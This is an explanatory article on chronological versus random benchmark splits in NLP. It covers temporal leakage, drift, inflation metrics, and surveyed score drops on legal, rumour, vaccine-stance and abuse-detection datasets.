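# Chronological Train, Development and Test Splits in NLP Benchmarks

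## What is a chronological split, and what question does it answer?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to handle human language. An NLP benchmark is a collection of texts with the correct answers attached, such as contract clauses labeled by topic or court judgments labeled by outcome. Researchers train a model on one part of the collection and score it on another part not used in training. The split is the rule that assigns each text to a part.

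Researchers commonly split a benchmark either randomly or chronologically. In a random split, they assign each text to a part by chance, so all the parts cover the same years. In a chronological split, they sort the texts by date and cut the list at the boundary dates. The oldest texts form the training set, later ones the development set and the newest the test set. Many benchmarks also come with a standard split, a fixed division that the publishers release with the data so that everybody tests on the same texts. A standard split can be random, but it often follows the order of publication or sampling, as Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) note in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*.

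*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a chronological split for the task of predicting how much money the European Court of Human Rights awarded for harm such as suffering and humiliation. The dataset contains 14,575 judgments in which the court found a violation. The first 70%, from 1968 to July 2019, are for training. The next 10%, up to December 2021, are for development, and the last 20%, up to March 2026, are for testing. The paper orders judgments with the same date by their identifiers in the court's database, so no case appears in two sets. The split is meant to keep later judgments out of the data that researchers use to fit and select models.

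### Three sets and one assumption

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on the training set. The development set is for choosing between versions of the model, which may differ in design or in settings such as the learning rate. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) describes a further use that came with neural networks. The network passes over the training set several times, and the researcher scores it on the development set after each pass and keeps the version with the best score. The algorithm doesn't fit the weights to the development texts, but those texts affect which version is chosen, so the score on them tends to be too high.

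That leaves the test set for the final check. It works well for this only if researchers wait until the end to use it, and waiting has become less common. In van der Goot's sample of conference papers, half of those from 2010 scored fewer than four new models on the test data, compared with a quarter of those from 2020.

The test score from a random split is a fair forecast of performance on future texts only if the collected and future texts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Legal texts are not independent, because lawyers copy clauses from templates, and they are not identically distributed, because statutes and markets change from year to year. Søgaard and colleagues argue that what matters is how a system performs on the data people would expect it to handle, such as headlines from the same sources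 a year later, and that the annotated corpus may represent that data poorly.

### Ten clauses, split two ways

In an invented example, a law firm wants software to sort ten contract clauses by topic. A "force majeure" clause excuses the parties from performing because of events outside their control. LIBOR and SOFR are reference interest rates, and SOFR replaced LIBOR in dollar lending. Both splits below put seven clauses in the training set, one in the development set and two in the test set.

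| No. | Date | Clause | Topic | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mar 2015 | Loans bear interest at LIBOR plus 2%. | Interest | Training | Training |
| 2 | Sep 2015 | The Supplier shall comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. | Data protection | Training | Training |
| 3 | Apr 2016 | Neither party is liable for delay due to war, flood or strike. | Force majeure | Training | Training |
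| 4 | Feb 2017 | Loans bear interest at LIBOR plus 3%. | Interest | Test | Training |
| 5 | Nov 2017 | Neither party is liable for delay due to fire, flood or strike. | Force majeure | Training | Training |
| 6 | Jun 2018 | The Processor shall comply with the GDPR. | Data protection | Training | Training |
| 7 | May 2019 | The Processor shall report any data breach within 72 hours. | Data protection | Development | Training |
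| 8 | Oct 2020 | The parties may suspend performance during an epidemic or quarantine. | Force majeure | Test | Development |
| 9 | Mar 2022 | Advances carry a margin of 2% over Term SOFR. | Interest | Training | Test |
| 10 | Aug 2022 | The parties may suspend performance during an epidemic or lockdown. | Force majeure | Training | Test |

Under the random split, the model trains on clauses from the whole period, March 2015 to August 2022. The first test item, clause 4, differs from training clause 1 by one digit. The second, clause 8, differs by one word from training clause 10, which a lawyer wrote 22 months after clause 8. A program that does little more than match words will get both right.

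Under the chronological split, the training data ends in May 2019. It includes LIBOR but not SOFR, and its force majeure clauses concern floods and strikes. Both test clauses use wording absent from the training data, so the word-matching program may well miss both. Clause 8, in the development set, can help the researcher choose a version that handles epidemic clauses, but the model does not learn the word "epidemic" from it.

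A test text that is almost identical to a training text, like clause 4, is a near-duplicate. Real collections contain many of them. *It's about Time* (2023), a study of rumour detection on social media, gives an example from Twitter 15, a collection of posts. A random split put four posts on rumours about the actor Paul Walker in the test set and six similar ones in the training set.

### What each split estimates

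A chronological split estimates performance on texts written later than the training data, whereas a random split estimates performance on unseen texts from the same period. Neither estimate is wrong in itself, but a random-split score is misleading when presented as an estimate of performance on later texts.

Validity here means the match between a score and the claim someone bases on it. Suppose the law firm has an archive of contracts from 2015 to 2022, labels a random thousand clauses by hand and wants software to label the rest. The unlabelled clauses come from the same years as the labelled ones, so a random split imitates the job exactly. If the firm instead wants to sort next year's contracts, the same score doesn't measure how well the software will do that. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for finding such errors in machine-learning studies, states the general condition that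 an evaluation is meaningful only when the split matches the prediction task the model is meant to support.

Forecasting is the clearest case for a split by date. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a model that estimates how a lawsuit will end from the filings so far. The training set contains the 80% of cases that began earliest, and the test set contains the latest 20%, about 20,000 cases with 140,000 documents. The model is therefore tested on later cases than those it was trained on, as it would be used in practice. Splitting by case keeps all of a lawsuit's documents in the same set, whereas splitting by document date could divide them, since a lawsuit can run for years.

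A chronological score measures performance on only one future period, at one distance from the training data. In the human rights benchmark, the last test judgment came more than six years after the last training judgment, while a user who retrains every year would face a much shorter gap. The score also applies to the next period only if texts change about as much after the test set as they did before it.

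The debate over these choices in NLP dates from 2018, when Huang and Paul pointed out in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification* that developers often build classifiers for data that does not yet exist, and advised taking test data from the chronological end of a corpus. In *We need to talk about standard splits* (2019), Gorman and Bedrick recommended repeated random splits to guard against models that do well on one fixed test set by chance. Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits overestimate performance on new texts. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos extended the debate to legislation in 2021 with *MultiEURLEX*, a dataset of 65,000 European Union laws. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) still found no consensus.

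### Leakage and drift

Two separate things make a random split differ from a chronological one, and the literature often runs them together.

Temporal leakage occurs when a model receives, in training or in its input, information from after the date at which it is supposed to be predicting. Clause 8 is an example, because a test of how well the software would have sorted clauses in October 2020 should not include a training clause from August 2022. Clause 1 does not cause leakage for clause 4, because clause 1 is older and a firm in 2017 would have had it on file.

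Training data can reveal the answer to a test question without containing the question itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which concerns large language models tested on questions about past events, explains this using two dates. The first, t₀, is the cutoff for what a genuine forecaster could have known, and the second, T, is the later date at which the model's training data ends. Events after t₀ determine the answer and leave traces in what people write between t₀ and T, so a model trained on that writing can learn the answer. For example, a model asked whether a country would enter a recession by the end of 2023 may simply recall that it did.

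Leakage through the input is harder to spot, because sorting by date does not prevent it. Most research on predicting court decisions uses the published judgment as input. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, criticizes this practice because judges write these texts after they have reached the outcome. Even a judgment from the newest part of a chronological test set can therefore reveal its outcome. To avoid this, Pu and colleagues withhold the parties' claims about compensation, the court's reasoning on it and the operative part of the judgment. The litigation study also guards against leakage in its statistics by computing the win rates of judges and law firms only from cases that ended before the case in question began.

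Temporal drift is change over time in the texts, in how often each label occurs, or in which label is correct for a given text. The move from LIBOR to SOFR is drift in the texts. Data protection makes up three of the seven training clauses in the chronological split and none of the test clauses, which would be drift in label frequency if the collection were large enough to rule out chance. The third kind would occur if the firm moved epidemic clauses to a new "public health" label in 2021, because the same wording would then have a different correct label.

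The first two occur in real collections. In news headlines, Søgaard and colleagues found "US" gradually replacing "U.S.", and a headline generator trained on 1999 to 2003 produced the newer spelling more often than one trained on 1994 to 1998. In the EU laws, whose training set ends in 2010, 371 of the topics in use occur only in the development and test sets, so no model can learn them from the training laws. Drift can also be cyclical. Huang and Paul give the example of hotel reviews, which people may write differently in winter and summer.

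A careful researcher can remove leakage, which is a fault in the experiment, but drift is a property of the texts and remains however well the experiment is run. Either can occur without the other. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) includes a design that separates them. It compares a random split with a forward chronological split (the oldest 70% of rumours for training, the next 10% for development, the newest 20% for testing) and a backward split, which trains on the newest rumours and tests on the oldest. The backward split contains as much drift as the forward one, since the training and test periods are equally far apart. Treated as a forecast, it also has leakage, because every training text is newer than the test texts.

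### Inflation and the units it comes in

Inflation is the score on a random split minus the score on a chronological split of the same data. Some researchers divide the first score by the second instead. Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, split 49,799 news articles both ways, with sets of equal size, and trained models to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. They report both the difference and the ratio, and consider the difference easier to interpret. The ratio can be misleadingly large when the chronological score is close to zero. On a second news collection, one of their models had a ratio of 28.9 because its chronological score was only 0.001, on a scale where a constant guess earns zero.

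The gap comes from both leakage and drift, so their title is too simple in attributing it to leakage alone. A random split can let later information into the training data, and it also removes the drift that the model would meet in use. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this for the second collection, where the boundary falls around the arrival of COVID-19. The two scores also usually come from different test texts. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), on the moderation of online comments, avoids that problem by fixing the test set, the last eight months of comments, and changing only the training data. One training set overlaps with those months and the other ends before they begin.

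Inflation is measured in the units of the metric the researchers chose, and three metrics are common in this literature. Two are based on F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's assignments of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of texts needing that label that the model finds). F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct assignments, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of missed ones.

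Suppose a test set has eight interest clauses and two data protection clauses, and the model's only mistake is labelling a data protection clause as interest.

- **Macro-F1** computes F1 for each label and averages the results. Interest has TP = 8, FP = 1 and FN = 0, so its F1 is 16/17, or 0.94. Data protection has TP = 1, FP = 0 and FN = 1, so its F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. The average is 0.80.
- **Micro-F1** pools all the decisions first. In total TP = 9, FP = 1 and FN = 1, which gives 18/20, or 0.90.

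The same mistake lowers macro-F1 by twenty points and the other metric by ten, because macro-F1 gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. A drop concentrated in rare topics will therefore look worse in macro-F1.

Mean R-precision (mRP) suits collections in which documents can have several correct labels. For a document with k correct labels, the score is the share of the model's k most confident labels that are correct, and mRP is the average of these scores over all documents. If a regulation has three correct topics and two of them are among the model's top three, it scores 2/3. If a second regulation has one correct topic and the model ranks it first, it scores 1, and the mRP of the pair is 0.83. Chalkidis and colleagues use this metric for the EU laws, which carry about five topics each from a list of 7,390, most of them rare.

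## How much do scores fall when texts are split by date?

The largest gap for legislation is in the EU laws that Chalkidis and colleagues collected. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text in 2018, by training it further on the labelled laws. They did this once with a random split and once with a chronological one, using the English texts and having the model choose from all 7,390 topics. In the chronological split, the 55,000 training laws date from 1958 to 2010, the 5,000 development laws from 2010 to 2012 and the 5,000 test laws from 2012 to 2016.

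With the random split, the mRP was 99.2 on the training laws, 74.7 on the development laws and 74.0 on the test laws, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the chronological split, it was 96.7, 58.7 and 48.4. The random split inflates the test score by 25.6 points. For a law with five topics, that is roughly the difference between 3.7 and 2.4 correct topics among the model's top five.

Both models reproduced the labels of their own training laws almost perfectly, so a poor fit to the training data does not explain the lower score. The development and test scores differ by only 0.7 points under the random split, because both sets are random samples from the same years, but the score drops another 10.3 points between development and test under the chronological split. Even with a chronological split, then, the development score overestimates performance on laws from 2012 to 2016.

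### Few labels and many

A list of 7,390 topics is an extreme case. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, repeated the comparison with much shorter lists on three collections. UK-LEX contains 36,500 UK laws, EUR-LEX is the same set of 65,000 EU laws, and BioASQ is a sample of 100,000 biomedical articles. Each collection has a small label set (16 to 20 topics) and a medium one (69 to 112). The model was a small version of BERT, pretrained on legal text for the two law collections.

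When texts were split by date, micro-F1 fell by 7.5 to 9.2 points on legislation. On UK-LEX, it fell from 89.3 to 80.4 with 18 topics and from 78.2 to 69.2 with 69. On EUR-LEX, it fell from 86.8 to 79.3 with 20 topics and from 77.6 to 68.4 with 100. Scores fell less on BioASQ, from 86.5 to 86.0 with 16 topics and from 71.9 to 68.6 with 112.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that scores fall less on BioASQ because it has more training data and most of its labels are common. The gap between training and test dates may also contribute, since the UK training laws end in 2002 and the test laws run from 2008 to 2018, while the BioASQ training articles end in 2015 and the test articles run from 2018 to 2020. But the gap can't fully explain the difference, because the EU test laws are about as close in time to their training laws as the BioASQ test articles are to theirs, and the EU scores still fell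 much further.

The effect of a longer label list is clearest in the EU laws, because the boundary dates stay the same. Inflation in mRP is 5.3 points with 20 topics, 9.3 with 100 and 25.6 with 7,390. The last figure comes from a larger BERT model, so the three are not strictly comparable, but the difference in model size is unlikely to explain why inflation is nearly three times as large with 7,390 topics as with 100.

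In macro-F1, by contrast, inflation on UK-LEX appears smaller with more topics, at 12.2 points with 18 topics and 9.0 with 69. The medium label set, with 69 topics, contains many rare topics that the model handles badly under either split. Its macro-F1 is only 45.6 on the random split, which leaves less room for a drop. As a share of the random-split score, the loss is 14% with 18 topics and 20% with 69.

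Part of the loss on rare topics also comes from the training method. When Chalkidis and Søgaard used spectral decoupling, which penalizes overconfident predictions, macro-F1 on the chronological split of UK-LEX with 69 topics rose from 36.6 to 59.8. That is higher than the 45.6 that ordinary training reached on the random split.

### Keyphrases for court judgments

In the tasks above, the model picks topics from a list, but in *EUROPA*, by Salaün, Piedboeuf and colleagues (2024), it has to write them. The dataset contains 17,833 judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union in up to 24 languages. For each judgment, the model must produce the short phrases the court uses to describe the case, such as "old-age insurance" or "periods of insurance". The training judgments date from 1957 to 2010, the development judgments from 2011 to 2015 and the test judgments from 2016 to 2023.

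The researchers fine-tuned mBART50, a model that generates text in 50 languages, and calculated F1 over all the phrases it produced. They scored phrases that appear in the judgment (present) separately from phrases that don't (absent), which the model has to word on its own. For present phrases, F1 was 41.5 on the random split and 27.4 on the chronological one, a loss of about a third. For absent phrases, it was 18.1 and 7.0, a loss of about three-fifths.

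Scores fall partly because the court now attaches more phrases to its judgments, with an average of 5.4 in the training set, 8.3 in the development set and 10.5 in the test set. A model that has learned to stop after five or six phrases will miss nearly half of the answers in the test set, even if every phrase it writes is correct. Salaün and colleagues ran each model only once, so a one-point difference could be chance, but a 14-point difference almost certainly isn't. For scale, a version of mBART50 that reads longer inputs scored only 1.9 points higher on present phrases than the ordinary version.

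### Rumours

The widest gaps in this literature come from a study of rumour detection, which also reports a small one. In *It's about Time*, a University of Sheffield group compared the splits on four collections of social media posts, where the model has to decide whether a post is a rumour. After the group reduced the labels to two classes, Twitter 15 had about 740 posts and Twitter 16 about 410. PHEME has 5,802 tweets on nine breaking news events, and Weibo has 4,664 posts from the Chinese platform of that name.

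For the random split, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data at random into five parts, testing on each in turn and averaging the scores. The chronological split put 70% of the posts in the training set, 10% in the development set and 20% in the test set. This didn't work for Twitter 16 and Weibo, where the rumours and the non-rumours come from different periods. For those datasets, the researchers used a stratified chronological split, sorting each class by date separately, dividing it in the same proportions and merging the pieces. The dates are then in order only within each class, so a training post of one class can be newer than a test post of the other.

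BERT's macro-F1 fell from 91.5 to 47.2 on Twitter 16 and from 87.9 to 52.9 on Twitter 15 when the random split was replaced with a chronological one. Twitter 16's test set has equal numbers of rumours and non-rumours, so flipping a coin would score about 50. BERT therefore did no better than chance on the newer posts, although its score on the random split had made the task look almost solved. The test sets are small, with about 150 posts for Twitter 15 and 80 for Twitter 16, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Its direction is clear, because all three models the researchers tried lost at least 28 points on both collections.

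On PHEME, BERT's score fell from 84.8 to 73.7 when the posts were split by date. The researchers also trained BERT on some of the news events and tested it on one they had held out, and it scored 70.7. Splitting by event and by date lowered the score by similar amounts, which would make sense if the main difficulty were posts about unfamiliar stories.

On Weibo, BERT's score fell only from 91.2 to 87.5. The 91.2 may be a misprint for 92.2, since the precision and recall printed beside it are 92.3 and 92.2. If so, the drop was 4.7 points instead of 3.7. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weights for words and short phrases, lost 12.2 points on the same posts. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

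The gaps are much wider in the collections with hundreds of posts than in those with thousands, but four collections are too few to establish that size is the cause.

### Vaccine stance

The same group then studied COVID-19 vaccination, where most of the gaps are small. In *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023) used five collections of tweets labelled with the writer's attitude to the vaccines. The proportions were again 70%, 10% and 20%, and each score is an average of five runs. The collections are named after the researchers who built them.

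On the Cotfas collection of 2,792 tweets from November and December 2020, splitting by date lowered BERT's macro-F1 from 79.2 to 63.3, but its accuracy only from 79.4 to 74.5. The larger drop in macro-F1 suggests that the extra mistakes are in the less common classes.

The other four collections give much less reason for alarm:

- On the Poddar collection, with 1,700 tweets from January 2020 to March 2021, BERT went from 43.5 to 41.1.
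- On the Mu collection, with 3,101 tweets from November 2020 to April 2022, it went from 54.4 to 52.5.
- On the Chen collection, with 17,934 tweets in three languages, a multilingual version of BERT went from 62.7 to 57.9.
- On the Di Giovanni collection, also in three languages, the multilingual BERT scored slightly higher on the date split, with 42.0 against 41.6.

The last result doesn't show that later tweets are easier. A change of random seed can easily produce a difference that large, and a second multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.5 points lower on the date split. Scores in the low forties on a three-class task also mean that the model hardly learned the task under either split, so its score had little room to fall. The Mu collection is a better example of scores holding steady when texts are split by date. COVID-BERT, a BERT model further pretrained on text about the pandemic,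 scored 67.2 there on the random split and 67.7 on the chronological one.

Mu and colleagues conclude that models adapted to the subject lose less over time. COVID-BERT did lose less than plain BERT on all three English collections, including the Cotfas tweets, where it lost 10.8 points and plain BERT lost 15.9. The evidence is mixed for a second adapted model, which had further pretraining on tweets about vaccines. It lost 3.4 points on the Poddar collection, more than plain BERT did.

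### Abusive language and misinformation

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares random and chronological splits on five collections in four languages. Its chronological splits are stratified, so the share of abusive posts is the same in every set.

Splitting by date lowered scores most on Waseem, a collection of 16,906 English tweets from 2013 to 2016. There, the macro-F1 of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, fell from 83.26 to 66.33. On Sanguinetti, which has 3,962 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, an Italian BERT fell from 74.85 to 65.13. Scores fell by less than one point on the other three datasets, from 88.49 to 87.99 on Founta (37,881 English tweets from ten days in 2017), from 73.44 to 72.67 on Pereira (6,000 Spanish tweets from ten months of 2017), and from 77.52 to 76.81 on Jiang (8,769 Chinese comments from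 eight years). Logistic regression scored 1.26 points higher on Founta and 1.19 points higher on Pereira when the split was by date.

An average over classes can hide a large drop in one class. On Waseem, a RoBERTa model with extra training on hate speech found 84.0% of the abusive tweets in the random test set but only 40.2% of those in the chronological one. Its precision rose from 82.6 to 88.0, meaning that the tweets it flagged were more often abusive. A moderator using the model would still miss most new abuse, which is hard to tell from the overall macro-F1 of 74.71.

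Jin and colleagues traced much of the Waseem gap to the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. The people who collected the tweets had used the show as a search term, and insults aimed at its contestants appear almost only in the newest part of the data. Removing such topical words from the texts shrank the gap for the hate-speech model from 12.93 to 9.65 points, but it also lowered both scores.

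As a control, the study also had OpenAssistant 30B, a general chat model, classify the tweets from an instruction, without training on the collection, so the choice of split could change only the test tweets. The model scored 64.26 on the random test set of Waseem and 71.48 on the chronological one. The newer tweets were thus easier for it, perhaps because 8.40% of them contain a swear word, compared with 5.60% of the random sample. If they were also easier for RoBERTa, its 16.93-point drop understates how much it lost by training on older tweets.

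Guan (2026) reports in *Latent States in Neural Networks* that Stepanova and Ross tested misinformation classifiers in 2023 on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts with images, in which some posts are true and others are satirical, manipulated or misleading. The classifiers did worse on later posts than on a random split, and here too the loss was concentrated in the minority classes.

### Newer models and better controls

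Almost all these scores come from BERT and its close relatives, so they are outdated as a measure of what language models can do. One comparison with a more recent model found practically no gap between random and chronological splits. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) used 10,393 American newspaper articles from 1900 to 2012, which human readers had labelled by whether they concern uncertainty about economic policy. The chronological test set is the 818 articles from 2006 to 2012. Hartley fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and it reached an F1 of 77.52 on the random split and 77.16 on the chronological one. Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, scored 76.65 and 77.07.

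Those scores are not enough to credit the newer model with a smaller gap, because they are for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Hartley cut the articles at 512 tokens, the newer model had the larger gap. Llama's F1 fell from 76.62 to 72.09 with the split by date, while BERT's fell from 73.67 to 71.16. Llama had also learned from general text written long after 2012, so the test articles were not later than all of its training data.

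Hartley also acknowledges the usual problem that the two test sets contain different articles. In the random test set, 47.5% of articles are relevant, compared with 39.5% in the chronological one. Llama was better at ranking relevant articles above irrelevant ones in the chronological test set, which suggests that articles from 2006 to 2012 are easier than the average for the century. An easier test set could hide a loss from training on older text.

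The study of comment moderation avoided this by keeping the test texts fixed. Liu, Han and Huang (2025), in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, did the same with Trustpilot customer reviews in four languages. They divided the reviews in each language into four periods, with equally large training sets. They then compared models trained on an earlier period with models trained on the later one, testing both on the later period. The English, French and Danish classifiers lost more than 3% between the first period and the last, and losses generally grew with the distance between periods. These losses are smaller than many of the gaps above, but the English and French reviews cover only 2011 to 2014.

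Scores fall more over longer periods. Holzinger and Colletti (2026, *Drift Happens*) cite a drop of about 20% for classifying scientific papers by field when the data is split by date. In their own experiments on paper abstracts and Amazon reviews, they trained on all texts up to a given date and tested on held-out texts from the same years and from later years. Models with a frozen pretrained encoder scored lower at first than the best models trained on the task, but their scores fell more slowly.

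The same subtraction works for pretraining itself. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model with 411 million weights on the web text of each year, from three large collections that begin in 2013. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, then the excess error is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

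The drop in scores was smallest when the training and test texts came from neighbouring years, and it grew steadily with the number of years between them. The drop was also larger when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. A random split mixes both directions, so it averages the two.

The strongest current models are often used without any training on the benchmark, so there is no training set to split, but the date of the test texts still matters. Thomas and colleagues scored two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 year by year. Both versions did worse on more recent papers in SCIDOCA, which tests predicting the citations of scientific papers, and better on more recent articles in StreamingQA, which tests answering questions about news. A single score over all years hides both trends. The researchers also tested 19 open models on 12 dated collections and used past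 scores to predict the next year's score. Using only the most recent year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with using the mean of all earlier years.

### The results side by side

The table orders the direct comparisons by inflation. Where a study tested several models, the row gives the result for plain BERT or the nearest equivalent. The metrics differ, so a point of mRP in the third row isn't the same as a point of macro-F1 elsewhere. A negative number means the score was higher on the chronological split.

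| Dataset | Labels | Model | Metric | Random | Chronological | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 16, rumours | 2 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| Twitter 15, rumours | 2 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| MultiEURLEX, EU laws | 7,390 | BERT | mRP | 74.0 | 48.4 | 25.6 |
| Waseem, abuse | 2 | RoBERTa | Macro-F1 | 83.26 | 66.33 | 16.93 |
| Cotfas, vaccine stance | 3 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 15.9 |
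| EUROPA, present phrases | none | mBART50 | F1 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 14.1 |
| UK-LEX, UK laws | 18 | Small LEGAL-BERT | Macro-F1 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 12.2 |
| EUR-LEX, EU laws | 20 | Small LEGAL-BERT | Macro-F1 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| EUROPA, absent phrases | none | mBART50 | F1 | 18.1 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| PHEME, rumours | 2 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 11.1 |
| Sanguinetti, abuse | 2 | Italian BERT | Macro-F1 | 74.85 | 65.13 | 9.72 |
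| EUR-LEX, EU laws | 100 | Small LEGAL-BERT | Macro-F1 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
| UK-LEX, UK laws | 69 | Small LEGAL-BERT | Macro-F1 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 9.0 |
| Chen, vaccine stance | 4 | Multilingual BERT | Macro-F1 | 62.7 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Weibo, rumours | 2 | Chinese BERT | Macro-F1 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 3.7 |
| Poddar, vaccine stance | 3 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 43.5 | 41.1 | 2.4 |
| Mu, vaccine stance | 4 | BERT | Macro-F1 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 1.9 |
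| BioASQ, biomedical articles | 112 | Small BERT | Macro-F1 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 1.1 |
| BioASQ, biomedical articles | 16 | Small BERT | Macro-F1 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 1.0 |
| Pereira, abuse | 2 | Spanish BERT | Macro-F1 | 73.44 | 72.67 | 0.77 |
| Jiang, abuse | 2 | Chinese BERT | Macro-F1 | 77.52 | 76.81 | 0.71 |
| Founta, abuse | 2 | RoBERTa | Macro-F1 | 88.49 | 87.99 | 0.50 |
| Newspaper articles, policy uncertainty | 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | 77.52 | 77.16 | 0.36 |
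| Di Giovanni, vaccine stance | 3 | Multilingual BERT | Macro-F1 | 41.6 | 42.0 | −0.4 |

On social media, large gaps are most clearly associated with datasets collected around particular events. Twitter 15, Twitter 16, PHEME and Waseem all contain clusters of posts about one story or one television show, which a random split spreads across the training, development and test sets. Jiang, by contrast, was collected by searching for general words such as "feminism", and its gap is under one point over eight years.

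The length of time a dataset covers does not reliably predict how far scores fall. Jin and colleagues found that gaps in abuse detection tended to widen with the time span, except in the Jiang dataset, but this pattern does not hold across tasks. Scores fall by 15.9 points on the Cotfas tweets, which span about a month just after the first announcement of a vaccine, but barely fall on newspaper articles covering more than a century. How fast the subject changes seems to matter more than how many years pass. Dataset size is not a reliable predictor either, since the two smallest datasets have the widest gaps but the collection of 65,000 EU laws has the next widest.

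For legislation, the drop in scores is associated with the number of rare labels and with changes in labelling practice, such as the growing number of phrases per judgment in EUROPA. The evidence for the first association is stronger, because Chalkidis and Søgaard varied the length of the label list on the same texts, which is close to an experiment. No one in these studies trained a model on EUROPA with the number of phrases held constant. Most of the other associations come from comparing whole datasets that differ in language, size, subject and method of collection all at once.

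## Why does a random split give a higher score?

A random split makes a test easier in two ways. It can cause overlap, where related texts, such as two posts repeating the same rumour, are divided between the training and test sets. It also gives every set the same mix of years, so the test set covers no period missing from the training data and drift does little to lower the score. Comparing one random-split score with one chronological-split score can't separate these causes, but experiments that change one thing at a time can partly do so.

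### What can change from year to year

Let x be a text and y its label, and let p_t(x, y) be the probability of drawing that text with that label from the texts written at time t. This probability factors in two ways:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(y) · p_t(x | y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y | x)

Here p_t(y) is how often the label occurs, p_t(x | y) is how people word texts with that label, p_t(x) is how common the text is overall, and p_t(y | x) is how likely the label is to be correct for that text.

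A random split draws the training and test sets from the same average of p_t over all dates. A chronological split draws the training set from the average over early dates and the test set from the average over late ones. If p_t never changed and the texts were independent, the two splits would give the same score apart from chance. Drift is a change in any of the factors, and every kind of drift occurs in law.

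Label frequency changes when events change what courts or legislatures deal with. In Ukraine, military criminal cases surged after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. For a program that sorts judgments by type of offence, these cases would make up a far larger share of judgments from 2023 than of training data from 2019.

A law's wording can change without changing the answer to a question about it. Section 1533 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" on divorce, and the 2025 text refers to "each spouse" instead. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of questions from Thai court decisions, pairs this amendment with a case about whether a couple should split two plots of land in half, and the answer is the same under either text.

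The correct label for the same text can also change. In another case from the benchmark, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section in force did not list siblings among the heirs. The legislature added siblings in 2015, so the same claim would probably succeed today. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such statutory revisions into 31 types to test models that predict judgments.

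Researchers don't agree on names for these changes. Holzinger and Colletti use "covariate shift" for a change in p(x) with p(y | x) unchanged, "label shift" for a change in p(y), and "concept drift" for a change in p(y | x). Chalkidis and colleagues use "temporal concept drift" more broadly, for differences in label frequency and phrasing. A paper may therefore report concept drift without evidence that the correct label for any text has changed.

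The factors also depend on each other. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which sets out the same categories, defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. This shift alone changes the best answer for some texts. Suppose the clause "The Supplier shall notify the Customer without delay" makes up 1% of force majeure clauses and 1% of data protection clauses. If force majeure clauses are twice as common as data protection clauses in the training years, the best guess for this wording is force majeure, at odds of two to one. If data protection clauses are twice as common as force majeure clauses in the test years, the best guess becomes data protection, although lawyers word both types exactly as before.

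### How far label frequencies move

The usual measure of a change in label frequency is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same labels, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose half of a firm's training clauses concern interest, a quarter data protection and a quarter force majeure, while in the test set interest has a quarter, data protection a quarter and force majeure half. The divergence of the test set from the training set is then

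0.25 ln(0.25/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.25) = −0.173 + 0 + 0.347 = 0.173 (from unrounded terms).

If a label occurs in the test set but never in training, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. Researchers avoid this by adding a small amount to the zero counts or by leaving those labels out. The result depends on that choice, so KL values are best compared within one study.

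Chalkidis and colleagues calculated the divergence for the EU laws under both splits. The topics form a hierarchy, which let them repeat the calculation with broader and narrower labels.

| Labels | Random, training to test | Chronological, training to development | Chronological, training to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (top level) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 127 (second level) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
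| 567 (third level) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
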